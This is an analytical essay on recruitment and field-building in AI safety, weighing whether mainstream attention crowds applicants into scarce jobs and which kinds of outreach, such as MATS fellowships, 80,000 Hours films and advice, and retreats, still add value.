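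Alice doesn't know how many others are applying or how talent is distributed among them, so she can't tell where she ranks or whether to try. The organisations that encourage her don't bear the losses if she fails, and they can point to growing numbers of applicants as a success. In one heavy-tailed example, the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but more than 178,000 would find it worthwhile to apply. The inputs are invented, so the size of the gap means little. The gap arises because one more application costs Alice only $690, while the field would be better off without an additional applicant whose expected contribution is below $18,000.

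The problem is worst for mid-career people because they have the most to give up. A student who spends a summer on a fellowship loses little and may learn something useful for another career. Mid-career people can reduce the risk by applying for a few jobs before they resign, or by asking for a grant to cover the move and treating a refusal as a warning. The model also doesn't fit people who start organisations, because they aren't competing for an existing job.

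### Jobs that stay hard to fill

Employers still complain that they can't find people. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run leading organisations in the field. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the hardest people to find were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research.

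In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation, a research centre that hosts AI safety organisations, argued that the worst shortage was of generalists, such as programme managers, operations staff and founders. They estimated that around 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for other roles would train 300. A typical research vacancy drew dozens of qualified applicants. A generalist vacancy often drew hundreds of applicants, but at most five met the core requirements of general competence, commitment to the mission and knowledge of the field. They also thought that additional researchers were becoming less valuable, especially those outside the top tenth.

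They were launching a training programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. But Kairos also supports the student groups that supply many future researchers, and it had little to gain by saying that extra researchers now matter less.

If their figures are right, news coverage can bring more applicants for these jobs without filling them. It may attract a capable office manager who is worried about AI but won't know which organisations do what or why they disagree. Employers want people who have already learned this, and outreach can teach it. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes how hard it is to learn alone. Its author spent six months following advice closely and treating paid work as a side project, and had promising leads but no confirmed contract. One person's experience can't show whether employers were overlooking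 usable people or whether six months was too short, but in either case the shortage wasn't caused by too few people having heard of AI risk.

The evidence on other scarce roles is thinner. According to Zurek, technical organisations struggle to find senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, and recent advances in AI are reducing the need for juniors. However, MATS has no shortage of people offering to mentor. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2025–26, and mentor applications were growing even faster than fellow applications. A researcher may be willing to advise someone for three months without wanting to manage a team, and not everyone who volunteers to mentor is good at it.

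Kidd argues that a lack of founders is among the main constraints on the field, since each good founder creates jobs for others. Zurek suspected that the field could use more founders but found no solid evidence of a shortage, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. Zurek also warned that much of the published writing on hiring comes from Kidd, MATS and Coefficient Giving, so several reports of the same shortage may not be independent.

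### Entrants who create places

Some recruits create jobs for other people. Hobbhahn took one place at MATS and went on to found Apollo Research. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni founded an AI safety organisation. If each of those founders created ten jobs that would not otherwise exist, the average alumnus would have added one job, enough to offset the one they took.

It is hard to know whether the jobs would otherwise exist. If a funder with a fixed budget pays for ten researchers at a new organisation, it has less to spend on existing organisations. The new organisation adds jobs overall only if it attracts new money or uses money that funders would have left unspent. The second possibility is realistic, because grantmakers sometimes leave promising opportunities unfunded when they lack the staff to assess them.

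Training programmes can multiply in the same way. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two that came out of the Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched for generalists. One is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other prepares technical people for policy work in Washington. Both appeared within months of the residency's start in June. They add training places, but these ease crowding only if there are jobs afterwards.

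### Money from the AI companies

New money could create many more jobs. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. About half its staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity by up to three to one, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with another $53 billion at $95 a share.

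If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $760 million. Grantmakers in the field currently give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Assuming a year of one person's work costs $200,000, the $760 million would pay for 3,800 years of work, more than three times what the whole field did in 2025.

Little of this money has moved yet. Three days after the listing, Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for paying out to charities. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but Canelakes found that the company's listing documents describe those pledges as voluntary and revocable, with no recipients or timetable. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million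 commitment from the company went to a food bank and other causes around San Francisco.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) noted that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours global health as well as AI safety. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* described potential recipients as wary after their experience with FTX, whose promised grants disappeared when it collapsed in 2022.

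A fall in AI share prices could have a similar effect. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person relayed an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that the field's older donors were also heavily invested in AI, so older and newer sources of funding might shrink together. Someone recruited in 2026 because jobs seem about to multiply could finish training just as funders cut back.

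Even if the money arrives, grantmakers have to decide where it goes, and Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do that job in AI safety. Their number can grow quickly, though. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. If funders keep hiring at that rate, grantmaking capacity will grow faster than applications to MATS have, and the supply of senior staff may become a tighter limit than grantmaking.

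### Crowded fields and neglected questions

A field can have too many applicants and still have important questions that almost nobody works on. In *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, Leon Lang (2023) predicted that public attention would bring in more academics than any other kind of researcher, since most research happens at universities. Lang, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, had seen one faculty member there begin planning a course covering AI safety, while four others were at least reading about it. Lang suggested that if academics took over some questions, the field should put its own people and money into others.

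Commenters expected universities to favour work that is easy to publish, such as robustness (making systems resist hostile inputs) or explaining how a network reaches its outputs. One doubted that anyone could publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humanity to earn a doctorate. If they were right, a recruit who takes up that harder problem displaces nobody, while one who works on robustness may soon be competing with thousands of academics.

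There seems to be no count of academia's share of the field for 2025 or 2026, so Lang's main prediction is hard to check. Companies have begun to fund some of this work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. Its suggested topics included making such models safer to release, understanding how alignment fails, and measuring risk. A recruit who wants to work on those questions now has more support, but more people are probably working on them too.

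Researchers still seem to cluster. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding discourage ambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, replied that mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a neural network) had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people who did it could have done something else. He blamed some of the damage on its ambition, so he and Braun disagreed about what researchers should do instead, though both thought too many were doing the wrong things.

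MATS has moved in the direction that Braun dislikes. Kidd said in 2025 that it had shifted from theoretical towards experimental research, and that more of its mentors now looked mainly for skill at running experiments. Kidd approved of the change. An applicant who was new to AI and wanted to think about the nature of intelligence reported that finding a mentor for that was incredibly difficult. Such a person might displace nobody, because hardly anyone else wants to do the same work, but also has nowhere to apply.

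Someone working in AI policy gave similar advice to the former cybersecurity worker who had received so many rejections, saying that many very important topics had fewer than five people seriously working on them. The policy worker admitted to knowing less about technical topics and named none in particular. A newcomer who has read only the news can't tell which topics those are, and will probably apply for the same well-known fellowships as everyone else.

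## Does a large inflow make it more valuable to guide newcomers?

When a field is obscure, most people who find it were already looking for something like it. Someone who came across AI risk in 2015 had probably been reading philosophy blogs or machine learning papers and was half convinced. Once the field is famous, people also come because it is in the news or because a fellowship would look good on a CV. If these newcomers know less and care less, the value of an unguided entrant (v0) falls and guidance can add more.

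When mentors are already busy, a larger inflow makes their time more valuable only if it widens the gap in value between guided and unguided work, or if they can pick out the newcomers who will gain most. Suppose experienced researchers have time to guide 50 newcomers a year, and guidance raises the value of each one's work from 0.6 to 1. They add 50 × 0.4 = 20, whether 100 people arrive or 300. If the value of unguided work drops to 0.4 and guidance still raises it to 1, the same effort adds 30. But people who care less about the problem may also gain less from guidance. If guidance raises the value of their work only to 0.8, the total is 20 again, and if only to 0.7, it is 15.

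### LessWrong in April 2023

LessWrong faced such an inflow within five months of ChatGPT's release. By April 2023 its traffic had doubled in a year, and its moderators were debating whether such figures would double or grow fivefold by December. One moderator was downvoting many more new posts than before, and another feared that the new users came from a "worse distribution" than earlier ones. When the site was obscure, most newcomers had heard of it through related blogs or AI research, so they tended to fit in. Now they were arriving from search engines and news links because they wanted to talk about AI.

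Many newcomers repeated ideas that regular users had discussed for years. A moderator drafted replies to the most common ones, such as the proposal to build an AI that doesn't do anything. The moderator compared such an AI to a very expensive rock, because other people would still build AIs that did things.

The moderators had been approving anything at level 2 on an informal scale from 0 (spam) to 7 (the work of top researchers), with level 2 meaning earnest or adequately written. They now expected to require between 2.5 and 4, with level 4 meaning not asking beginners' questions. They held back new users' comments until a moderator had approved them, and told newcomers to absorb the site's core essays, which total over half a million words. As *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains, they also published what they rejected, usually with a reason, so that others could check their judgement.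 They considered refusing introductory questions about AI, but decided that people needed somewhere to ask them, and directed such questions to open threads where established users could answer.

The moderators could publish some weak posts when there were few new users, but with ten times as many they would have to reject some good posts to keep out enough bad ones. They also had less time for each person, and asked newcomers to make their main point clear in about three sentences. One new user found the downvotes on their early posts jarring, and believed that some friendly advice would have made their contributions much better. The inflow had increased the need for guidance while reducing how much each newcomer could get.

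This is good evidence about forums but weak evidence about careers. A bad post wastes more people's time than a bad job application, which only one or two recruiters read. Most people who post about AI never try to work on it, and those who do must convince an employer to hire them. The moderators also judged newcomers partly by whether they knew the site's own arguments, so a machine learning professor who had never read them might have looked like a beginner. The moderators were also acting before the damage became obvious. They had reason to think v0 was falling among people who post on LessWrong, but they did not track anyone's career.

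### The dispute over MATS fellows

In November 2025, the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* included a dispute about people much closer to a career. Kidd had argued that the field could grow quickly without losing quality because selective programmes could turn weak candidates away, and that the bar at MATS had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was astonished and said it was "very very obvious" that the median MATS fellow had been getting worse for several rounds. He said half the fellows couldn't really explain by the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. He allowed that fellows might be better at machine learning than before, but thought they were worse for the field.

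Kidd replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen. He agreed that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than three years earlier, and was glad of it. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows had been interested.

Habryka suggested that the ratings improved because the mix of mentors changed. If MATS takes on more mentors who mainly want programming skill, and finds them good programmers, the average rating will rise even if mentors who care about strategy are less satisfied than before. He wanted to see each mentor's ratings separately. Kidd conceded that this reading was basically correct, but called the change in what mentors wanted "a feature, not a bug".

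Someone who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 partly agreed with both of them, and guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The 2023 round had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Some 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered Yudkowsky's book on the subject. If that account is right, Kidd's selection process was removing the weakest candidates, but there were also fewer of the strongest, as Habryka had noticed.

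Kidd was measuring how well fellows do the research their mentors want, while Habryka cared whether they understand why that research matters and could choose the next project themselves. A fellow can do the research well without that understanding, so both men could be right about the trend. The implications for v1 depend on the mentors. If they choose good questions, a fellow who has never thought much about extinction can still do valuable work. Strategic understanding matters more if the mentors choose badly, or once the fellow has to choose projects alone.

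They also used different measures. Habryka described the median fellow, while Kidd believed that the number of fellows who are strong at connecting theory with experiments had generally risen even as their share fell. A visitor who chats with a few fellows at random will get a sense of the share but not the total number.

A MATS mentor in the same discussion wasn't satisfied with either standard. This mentor cared less about whether researchers worry about extinction than about whether they want to understand how intelligence works, and found most projects at a recent MATS showcase shallow. The mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 thinking, and wrote some blog posts at the end. Fellows now have a career incentive to produce something an employer can recognise, even when their mentor would prefer them to think.

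Mainstream attention may have had little to do with any decline. Another explanation in the thread was that the first rounds drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, most of whom had since been through the programme or at least applied. Suppose 150 such people existed in 2022 and 20 more reached that point each year. If MATS took 60 of them a year, it would use up the backlog in less than four years and could then find only 20 a year, even without mainstream attention to AI risk. To test this, MATS would need to know how long applicants in its earlier rounds had been engaged with AI safety.

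Habryka's complaint counts against the steering claim because he was describing fellows at the end of the programme. If he was right, three months of mentoring had failed to teach half of them the basic argument. Newcomers would then be starting with less and guidance would not be making up the difference, so v0 and v1 would both fall. The former fellow suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on questions such as why training might give an AI a drive to seek power. This would screen out people who hadn't learned the argument without teaching it to them.

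### How fast a field can absorb people

Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about diluting the field, though it has influenced funders. According to Kidd, a 2022 memo argued against building a mass movement for that reason, and AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year without any such concern.

One commenter answered him with the idea of an "Eternal September", named after the influx of newcomers to Usenet discussion boards that began in September 1993. When a group grows slowly, new members have time to learn what the older ones know and pass it on, but when it grows too fast, they mostly learn from each other. Strict selection at later stages doesn't solve this, because people develop by talking to good peers in local groups, long before they apply to a fellowship. Selection also takes up skilled people's time, and overloaded selectors miss good candidates.

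The effect depends on how fast the field grows. In a field that grows by a quarter each year and loses nobody, about half of the members have been there for at least three years. If it grew 1.8-fold a year, the rate Kidd gave for applications to MATS, only about one in six would have been there that long. The number of people working in the field was growing at roughly the slower rate, so newcomers with jobs still had plenty of experienced colleagues. Applicants did not, and a shortage of good guides would show first in student groups and online courses.

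### Recruits who went into capabilities work

Ignorance does more harm when it leads someone to make AI more dangerous. One person who replied to Kidd had helped recruit at workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, from 2018 to 2020. This recruiter's most obvious success was with someone uninterested in AI safety who decided to work on it over the course of their conversations. A few months later, that person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it in 2025. The recruiter guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm overall, but warned that anyone who changes someone else's career in a few conversations has little control over where it goes next.

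In the formula, this was a failure of recruitment. Without the workshop, the person would probably have stayed in the old job and done no harm, so outreach added an entrant with a negative v1. But if the news has already drawn someone towards AI and they might join OpenAI anyway, v0 is negative, and good advice could prevent some of the harm. The risk of creating capabilities researchers is therefore a reason to recruit more carefully, and possibly to do more steering.

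Few MATS alumni seem to have gone the same way, though the figures conflict. Kidd told the recruiter that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at leading AI companies. Someone at MATS later reported from the programme's career records that eight alumni worked in safety for each one in capabilities. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, so a ratio of 8 to 1 would put 10% in capabilities, five times Kidd's estimate. Kidd may have left out capabilities jobs at smaller companies. A researcher who looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, estimated that 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

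Some jobs are also hard to classify. In its 2024 survey, MATS eventually found three alumni who said they worked on capabilities. One was on the Anthropic team that does the initial training of new models, but another described their work as "AI safety-boosting startups".

If the ratio is 8 to 1, the two groups cancel out only if the average capabilities researcher does eight times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. The person who reported the ratio thought the balance was far more favourable, and guessed that it would take 10 to 100 new capabilities researchers to offset one new safety researcher, because safety is so much more neglected.

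Who counts as a safety researcher may matter more than any of this. Habryka believes that working at the leading companies has pressured many safety staff to understate the risks. By Kidd's figures, 22% of all alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. If you counted all of them as harmful, along with the 10% in capabilities, the ratio would fall from 8:1 to less than 2:1. That goes further than Habryka does, since some of these companies don't build advanced models, but it shows how much the 8:1 ratio depends on how you classify safety staff at companies.

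These ratios don't measure MATS's effect. MATS would need to compare them with the ratio among similar applicants it turned away. If those applicants split evenly between safety and capabilities, MATS may be steering people well, but if only one in twenty went into capabilities, MATS may be making things worse.

In a discussion of Asya's case for capacity-building, one commenter argued that earlier efforts to build the field had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who blames the field's early promoters for these companies must also credit them with creating a group of people who had worked on the problem for years and whom others now consult. Asya agreed, and thought that without those efforts the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding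 and less useful time to prepare. Both replies depend on guesses about what would have happened without the early field, which nobody can check.

The accusation has less force against outreach today. Asya expects any further acceleration to be much smaller, because AI already attracts enormous interest and money from people who have never worried about catastrophe. One more misdirected recruit adds little to that, so AI's fame has made v1 less likely to be very negative. Habryka thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending mainly on where it sends people. He favours work that puts them where they have reason to help others understand AI accurately, and opposes work that puts them where they have reason to build more powerful systems.

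### Does guidance change what people work on?

The stories that Asya collected include some clear changes of direction. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was vague and a bit weird. A call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him to find out more before deciding, and the adviser put him in touch with people doing the work. He turned down a trading firm, spent a year on three internships, and took a job at Anthropic. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, mentored him there, and Nanda found that the subject suited him. He now works at Google DeepMind. Aric Floyd left a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety was important but less convinced that theoretical research was the way to pursue it, and he now presents videos about AI. Like Adam's story, these show that guidance can redirect a career, but they don't show how often it does.

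Brief contact probably changes people's knowledge more than their behavior. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) surveyed school students before and after a one-day workshop, and 163 responded afterwards. Their self-rated knowledge of AI rose moderately (effect size r = 0.445), while the effects on career interest were small (below 0.3). The researchers doubted that a single day could alter anyone's long-term path. Adults who already know the subject may be even harder to influence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read short texts on AI safety became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Neither study followed people into jobs, and most of the school students were years away from starting work.

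A long fellowship influences people's work much more, at least while it lasts. MATS fellows work under a mentor, and Kidd said that MATS had accepted 75% of a recent round for a further six months. MATS therefore steers fellows largely through its choice of mentors, so that choice provokes arguments. One critic accused it of having "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, and that a committee of experts had advised on a difficult decision. The critic accepted his account of the facts and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still thought it was guiding people towards easy problems that wouldn't help.

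It is less clear whether the steering lasts. The published answers to MATS's 2025 alumni survey have no category for a change of research topic. MATS could find out using the 2026 applications it already has, which asked people which of five tracks interested them, such as theory, policy or experiments. It could look up what the applicants are working on two years later and compare those it accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If both groups have moved in the same direction, the shift came from the field as a whole, and v0 rose along with v1.

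### What newcomers can learn on their own

Much of what guidance used to provide is now free. In 2023, beginners on LessWrong still asked questions that the half a million words of available introductory material answered, though moderators would not have noticed the people who read it first and had no need to ask. Participants in ARENA's boot camp thought they could have learned the material alone in about twice the time. For technical skills, then, the value of a newcomer motivated enough to finish may be only slightly lower without guidance than with it.

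Meeting the right people is harder. One participant in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts on AI safety and AI ethics, described how difficult it was to connect people interested in human-centred AI with those who know about it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that choosing someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. Gabriel Wu, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Asya that older students in Harvard's AI safety group had spotted him early and kept reminding him to apply for things.

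An introduction can help a newcomer a great deal but help the field much less if an equally good candidate would otherwise have got the job. Introductions raise v1 for the field only when they help employers find better people or newcomers choose better work.

AI could change both values. In a comment on Asya's post, one person guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the research ability of the newest models, and said they would already put less effort into reaching beginners. Another commenter replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that capable newcomers can use the models to fill gaps in their knowledge. If the first commenter is right, models lower both v0 and v1 for research jobs and leave less for guidance to improve, whereas if the second is right, models raise v0 by teaching people who have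 no mentor. The first commenter accepted that their own argument applies much less to policy and communication.

### Guidance in an insular field

Guidance helps only if the guides know better than the newcomers, and several critics doubt that they do. Transformer, which is itself mainly funded by Coefficient Giving, described a field whose researchers share funders, offices, friends and partners, and where people can mistake groupthink for truth. It gave mechanistic interpretability as an example. Hendrycks called the surge of interest in that subject "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that eager trainees in mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods. Nanda found his vocation in this subject, so people can disagree about whether steering someone into it is a success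 or a mistake.

Critics outside the field go further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community with its own terminology and sources, and repeats an argument by Gebru and Torres that its intellectual roots lie partly in eugenics. That claim about the community's origins doesn't show that any particular advice to newcomers is wrong. Ahmed and colleagues observed the community's forums and prize competitions for a 2024 ethnography. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming an intellectual monoculture.

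Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so by this measure safety is only slightly more closed than ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both the safety and ethics lists, so many evidently write about both subjects even though they seldom collaborate across the two communities. The study left out LessWrong posts and unpublished papers, where the field may be more closed.

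Kidd responds to the charge of insularity by running MATS as a "broad church". It includes some mentors for the sake of diversity, puts people who disagree on the committee that selects them, and requires everyone to declare conflicts of interest. He expects the field to become less narrow as it grows. A sceptic in the same discussion expected new organisations to drift towards whatever the AI companies and the largest funder approve of, because they have no customers to tell them when they are wrong. Adding mentors won't do much to prevent this if they all need money from the same source.

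How far newcomers should trust their guides depends on how likely the field is to be right about its favourite topic. Suppose an unguided newcomer's work is worth 0.6, while a guided newcomer works on the favourite topic, which is worth 1 if the field is right about it and 0.2 if it is wrong. Guidance then raises the expected value only if the field has a better than 50% chance of being right. Even above that point, if the field is wrong, everyone who followed its advice will have made the same mistake, while people who chose for themselves will have tried a variety of things. In 80,000 Hours' experience, people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and field-building mostly prompts them to think harder about their options. That is somewhat reassuring, but a newcomer who knows only what the guides have taught will find it hard to notice that the guides are wrong.

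Guiding newcomers could also broaden the field. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics, so the connection depends on a few people. A mentor who persuaded a few newcomers from other disciplines to keep working with their old collaborators could noticeably increase that number. An influx from outside the usual circles makes such newcomers easier to find, though this helps only if mentors don't train them to work like everyone else.

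## Which kinds of outreach lost value, and which kept it?

Outreach that mainly spreads the idea of AI risk has probably lost the most value since 2022, because the news now spreads it too. Hardly any organisers have collected data that could confirm this.

### Adverts and films

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its newsletter list doubled from 279,000 to 563,000 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. In spring 2025, an internal analysis found that the adverts weren't attracting particularly promising people as cheaply as 80,000 Hours wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

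The most promising people may already have heard about AI risk by then, or the adverts may never have reached many of them. 80,000 Hours published no earlier figure, so we can't tell whether adverts got worse after 2023. But the doubling of the newsletter list was a poor guide to how many useful people the adverts had found.

80,000 Hours put some of its effort into films instead. In July 2025 it launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel, with a 34-minute film about the *AI 2027* forecast. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. A second film followed in October, about an episode in which Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours reported these results in December 2025:

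| | *AI 2027* film | MechaHitler film |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

An hour of someone's attention for 11 cents is very cheap, but 80,000 Hours has published nothing on how many viewers went on to take a course or a job. The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the films changed what people did, and it wasn't sure what it wanted viewers to do next. When it released a third film in 2026, 80,000 Hours admitted it could have made the next steps clearer. It had built a new web page for viewers who wanted more background, skills or opportunities, which might eventually show how many of them go further.

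The team guessed that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At that rate, the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between $0.33 and $33 for the first film. The team considered even the higher figure cheap compared with its other programmes. But this only compares two kinds of attention, and doesn't measure how many new researchers either one produces.

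The team also thought that film viewers were less likely than website readers to have found 80,000 Hours anyway. That suggests a low p0, but p1 may also be tiny for a casual viewer. The first film had 8.9 million views. If one view in 500,000 produced an extra entrant, it added about 18 people at roughly $9,000 each. BlueDot's 2022 course cost about the same, at £7,500 (about $10,000) per extra entrant on the cautious estimate. If the rate was one in five million, the same views added fewer than two people, at about $90,000 each.

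Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to rank AI safety channels in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), using minutes watched per dollar, adjusted for the audience and the message. The ranking depends heavily on the measure. When a commenter used views per dollar instead, a TikTok account came first by a wide margin and Robert Miles's channel came seventh out of ten, though Miles said the study had greatly overestimated his funding.

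Yet Miles's channel has the best evidence of changing careers. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at social gatherings in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. People had watched his own channel for about 773,000 hours, little more than half the figure for the first AI in Context film. His viewers have had up to ten years to change careers, and many found him through Computerphile, a channel for people who already like computer science. By December 2025, the film's viewers had had only a few months, so evidence of career changes may still emerge. But a YouTube audience drawn from the general public probably contains fewer future researchers per million viewers than Miles's audience does.

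### An appeal to laid-off workers

On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, inviting laid-off technology workers to consider AI safety. Within 24 hours, people had booked 27 calls. BlueDot then gave a small grant to run the post as an advert for 12 days. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, LinkedIn displayed it about 118,000 times, and 13 more people filled in an intake form after the calendar closed. Only about 11 of the 27 calls had taken place by early June, partly because some people cancelled or didn't turn up.

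The former Googler had expected callers who already took the risk seriously and needed help with next steps, but many needed an introduction to the field. People who had worked in trust and safety, the departments that deal with abuse on online platforms, assumed that AI safety was an extension of that job. One caller had been upset by a news story about a teenager's suicide and wanted to know how to catch such harms. The story had led this caller to a different problem from the one most of the field works on.

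An introductory talk that only warns people about AI now adds little, but one that explains what the field does and which jobs need which skills can still tell an experienced engineer something new. Sending people a link doesn't seem to be enough. When the former Googler opened a guide to the field with a software engineer and a job board with a senior product manager, both resources turned out to be too confusing for a newcomer to use alone.

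The appeal is weaker evidence about how many experienced people had found the field unaided, because someone who already had a job in it had no reason to book a call. The former Googler chose two callers for monthly coaching. One, a senior professional in Berkeley, had already read or watched something about AI safety, and the other, in London, had already applied for jobs that 80,000 Hours had listed. Both might have entered the field eventually without coaching, so coaching them was probably closer to steering than to recruiting. The callers who knew least may have had the lowest p0, but they were also the furthest from a job.

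By July the results included at least five applications to BlueDot, a place on a security residency for one mid-career programme manager, and an operations candidate in the late stages of interviews. The former Googler reported no completed hires, but only two months had passed. One commenter thought the timing was unusually good because AI risk was more prominent than ever, jobs were more plentiful and better paid, and it was clearer what people could do to help. This is a reason to expect that p1 rose along with p0. Repeating the appeal after the news of September 2026 would show whether callers now know more when they first call.

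### Groups, courses and retreats

University groups, the most common influence in Coefficient Giving's survey, no longer have to tell most students that AI might be dangerous. But Adam, who already knew that before he joined his group at Harvard, told Asya that without the group he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". News coverage has presumably left more students in that state. If so, groups can now do more good by giving worried students something to do than by convincing other students that AI is dangerous.

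Even before ChatGPT, much of what structured courses did was guide people who already wanted to work in the field. Most of those who entered it after BlueDot's 2022 course had said in their applications that they wanted to. News coverage sends courses more such people. Free curricula and chatbots compete with courses that teach only technical material, but a course with a deadline, a discussion group and a teacher who answers emails is harder to replace.

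In-person retreats have probably kept the most value per person. Asya speculates that people who have followed the subject online in a detached way often start to seriously consider changing careers when they meet others at a similar point in theirs. This would include students who have read the news but done nothing about it. Ryan Kidd of MATS was doing a physics doctorate in Queensland when a 2022 workshop brought him to Berkeley and introduced him to researchers and funders. He ranks the workshop third among the influences on his career, behind a university effective altruism group and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

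Aric Floyd, who presents AI in Context, attended the same workshop and thought the amount the organisers spent on each guest was "kind of absurd". He took the spending as a sign that it was worth his while in particular to think about the problem. If the expense is part of what persuades people, retreats will be hard to expand, because guests will feel less singled out as more people are invited.

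Asya also finds that programmes and events can work well without being exceptionally good, but most people who produce articles or videos should expect a small audience. So AI in Context's first film is a poor guide to what the next group of film-makers will achieve with $160,000.

### Career advice and events for officials

One-to-one advice is useful to people who already know about AI risk, because it starts from their own situation. Applications for advice from 80,000 Hours rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317, so the number of applications per call rose from about four to seven. 80,000 Hours had raised its standard for accepting applicants, and it named staffing as its main obstacle to growth. In 2026 it was aiming for about 300 calls a quarter, slightly fewer than in 2024, with four advisers.

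The rise in applications is weak evidence about p0. Applications grew faster before ChatGPT, from 909 in 2020 to 2,193 in 2021 and 5,663 in 2022, and the later growth coincided with the advertising. But the rise does mean one more applicant adds less than one more adviser. 80,000 Hours has also begun offering calls to talented people who haven't applied, which makes sense if applicants are the most likely to enter the field anyway.

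80,000 Hours' headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, has tried to count only the hires it caused. In the first half of 2025, it found 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone who hadn't applied and wasn't otherwise being considered. Those employers would probably have missed the candidates without the service, but the candidates might have found other jobs in the field. The service also misses many people. In a 2026 job advert, 80,000 Hours said that about half of the people eventually hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database.

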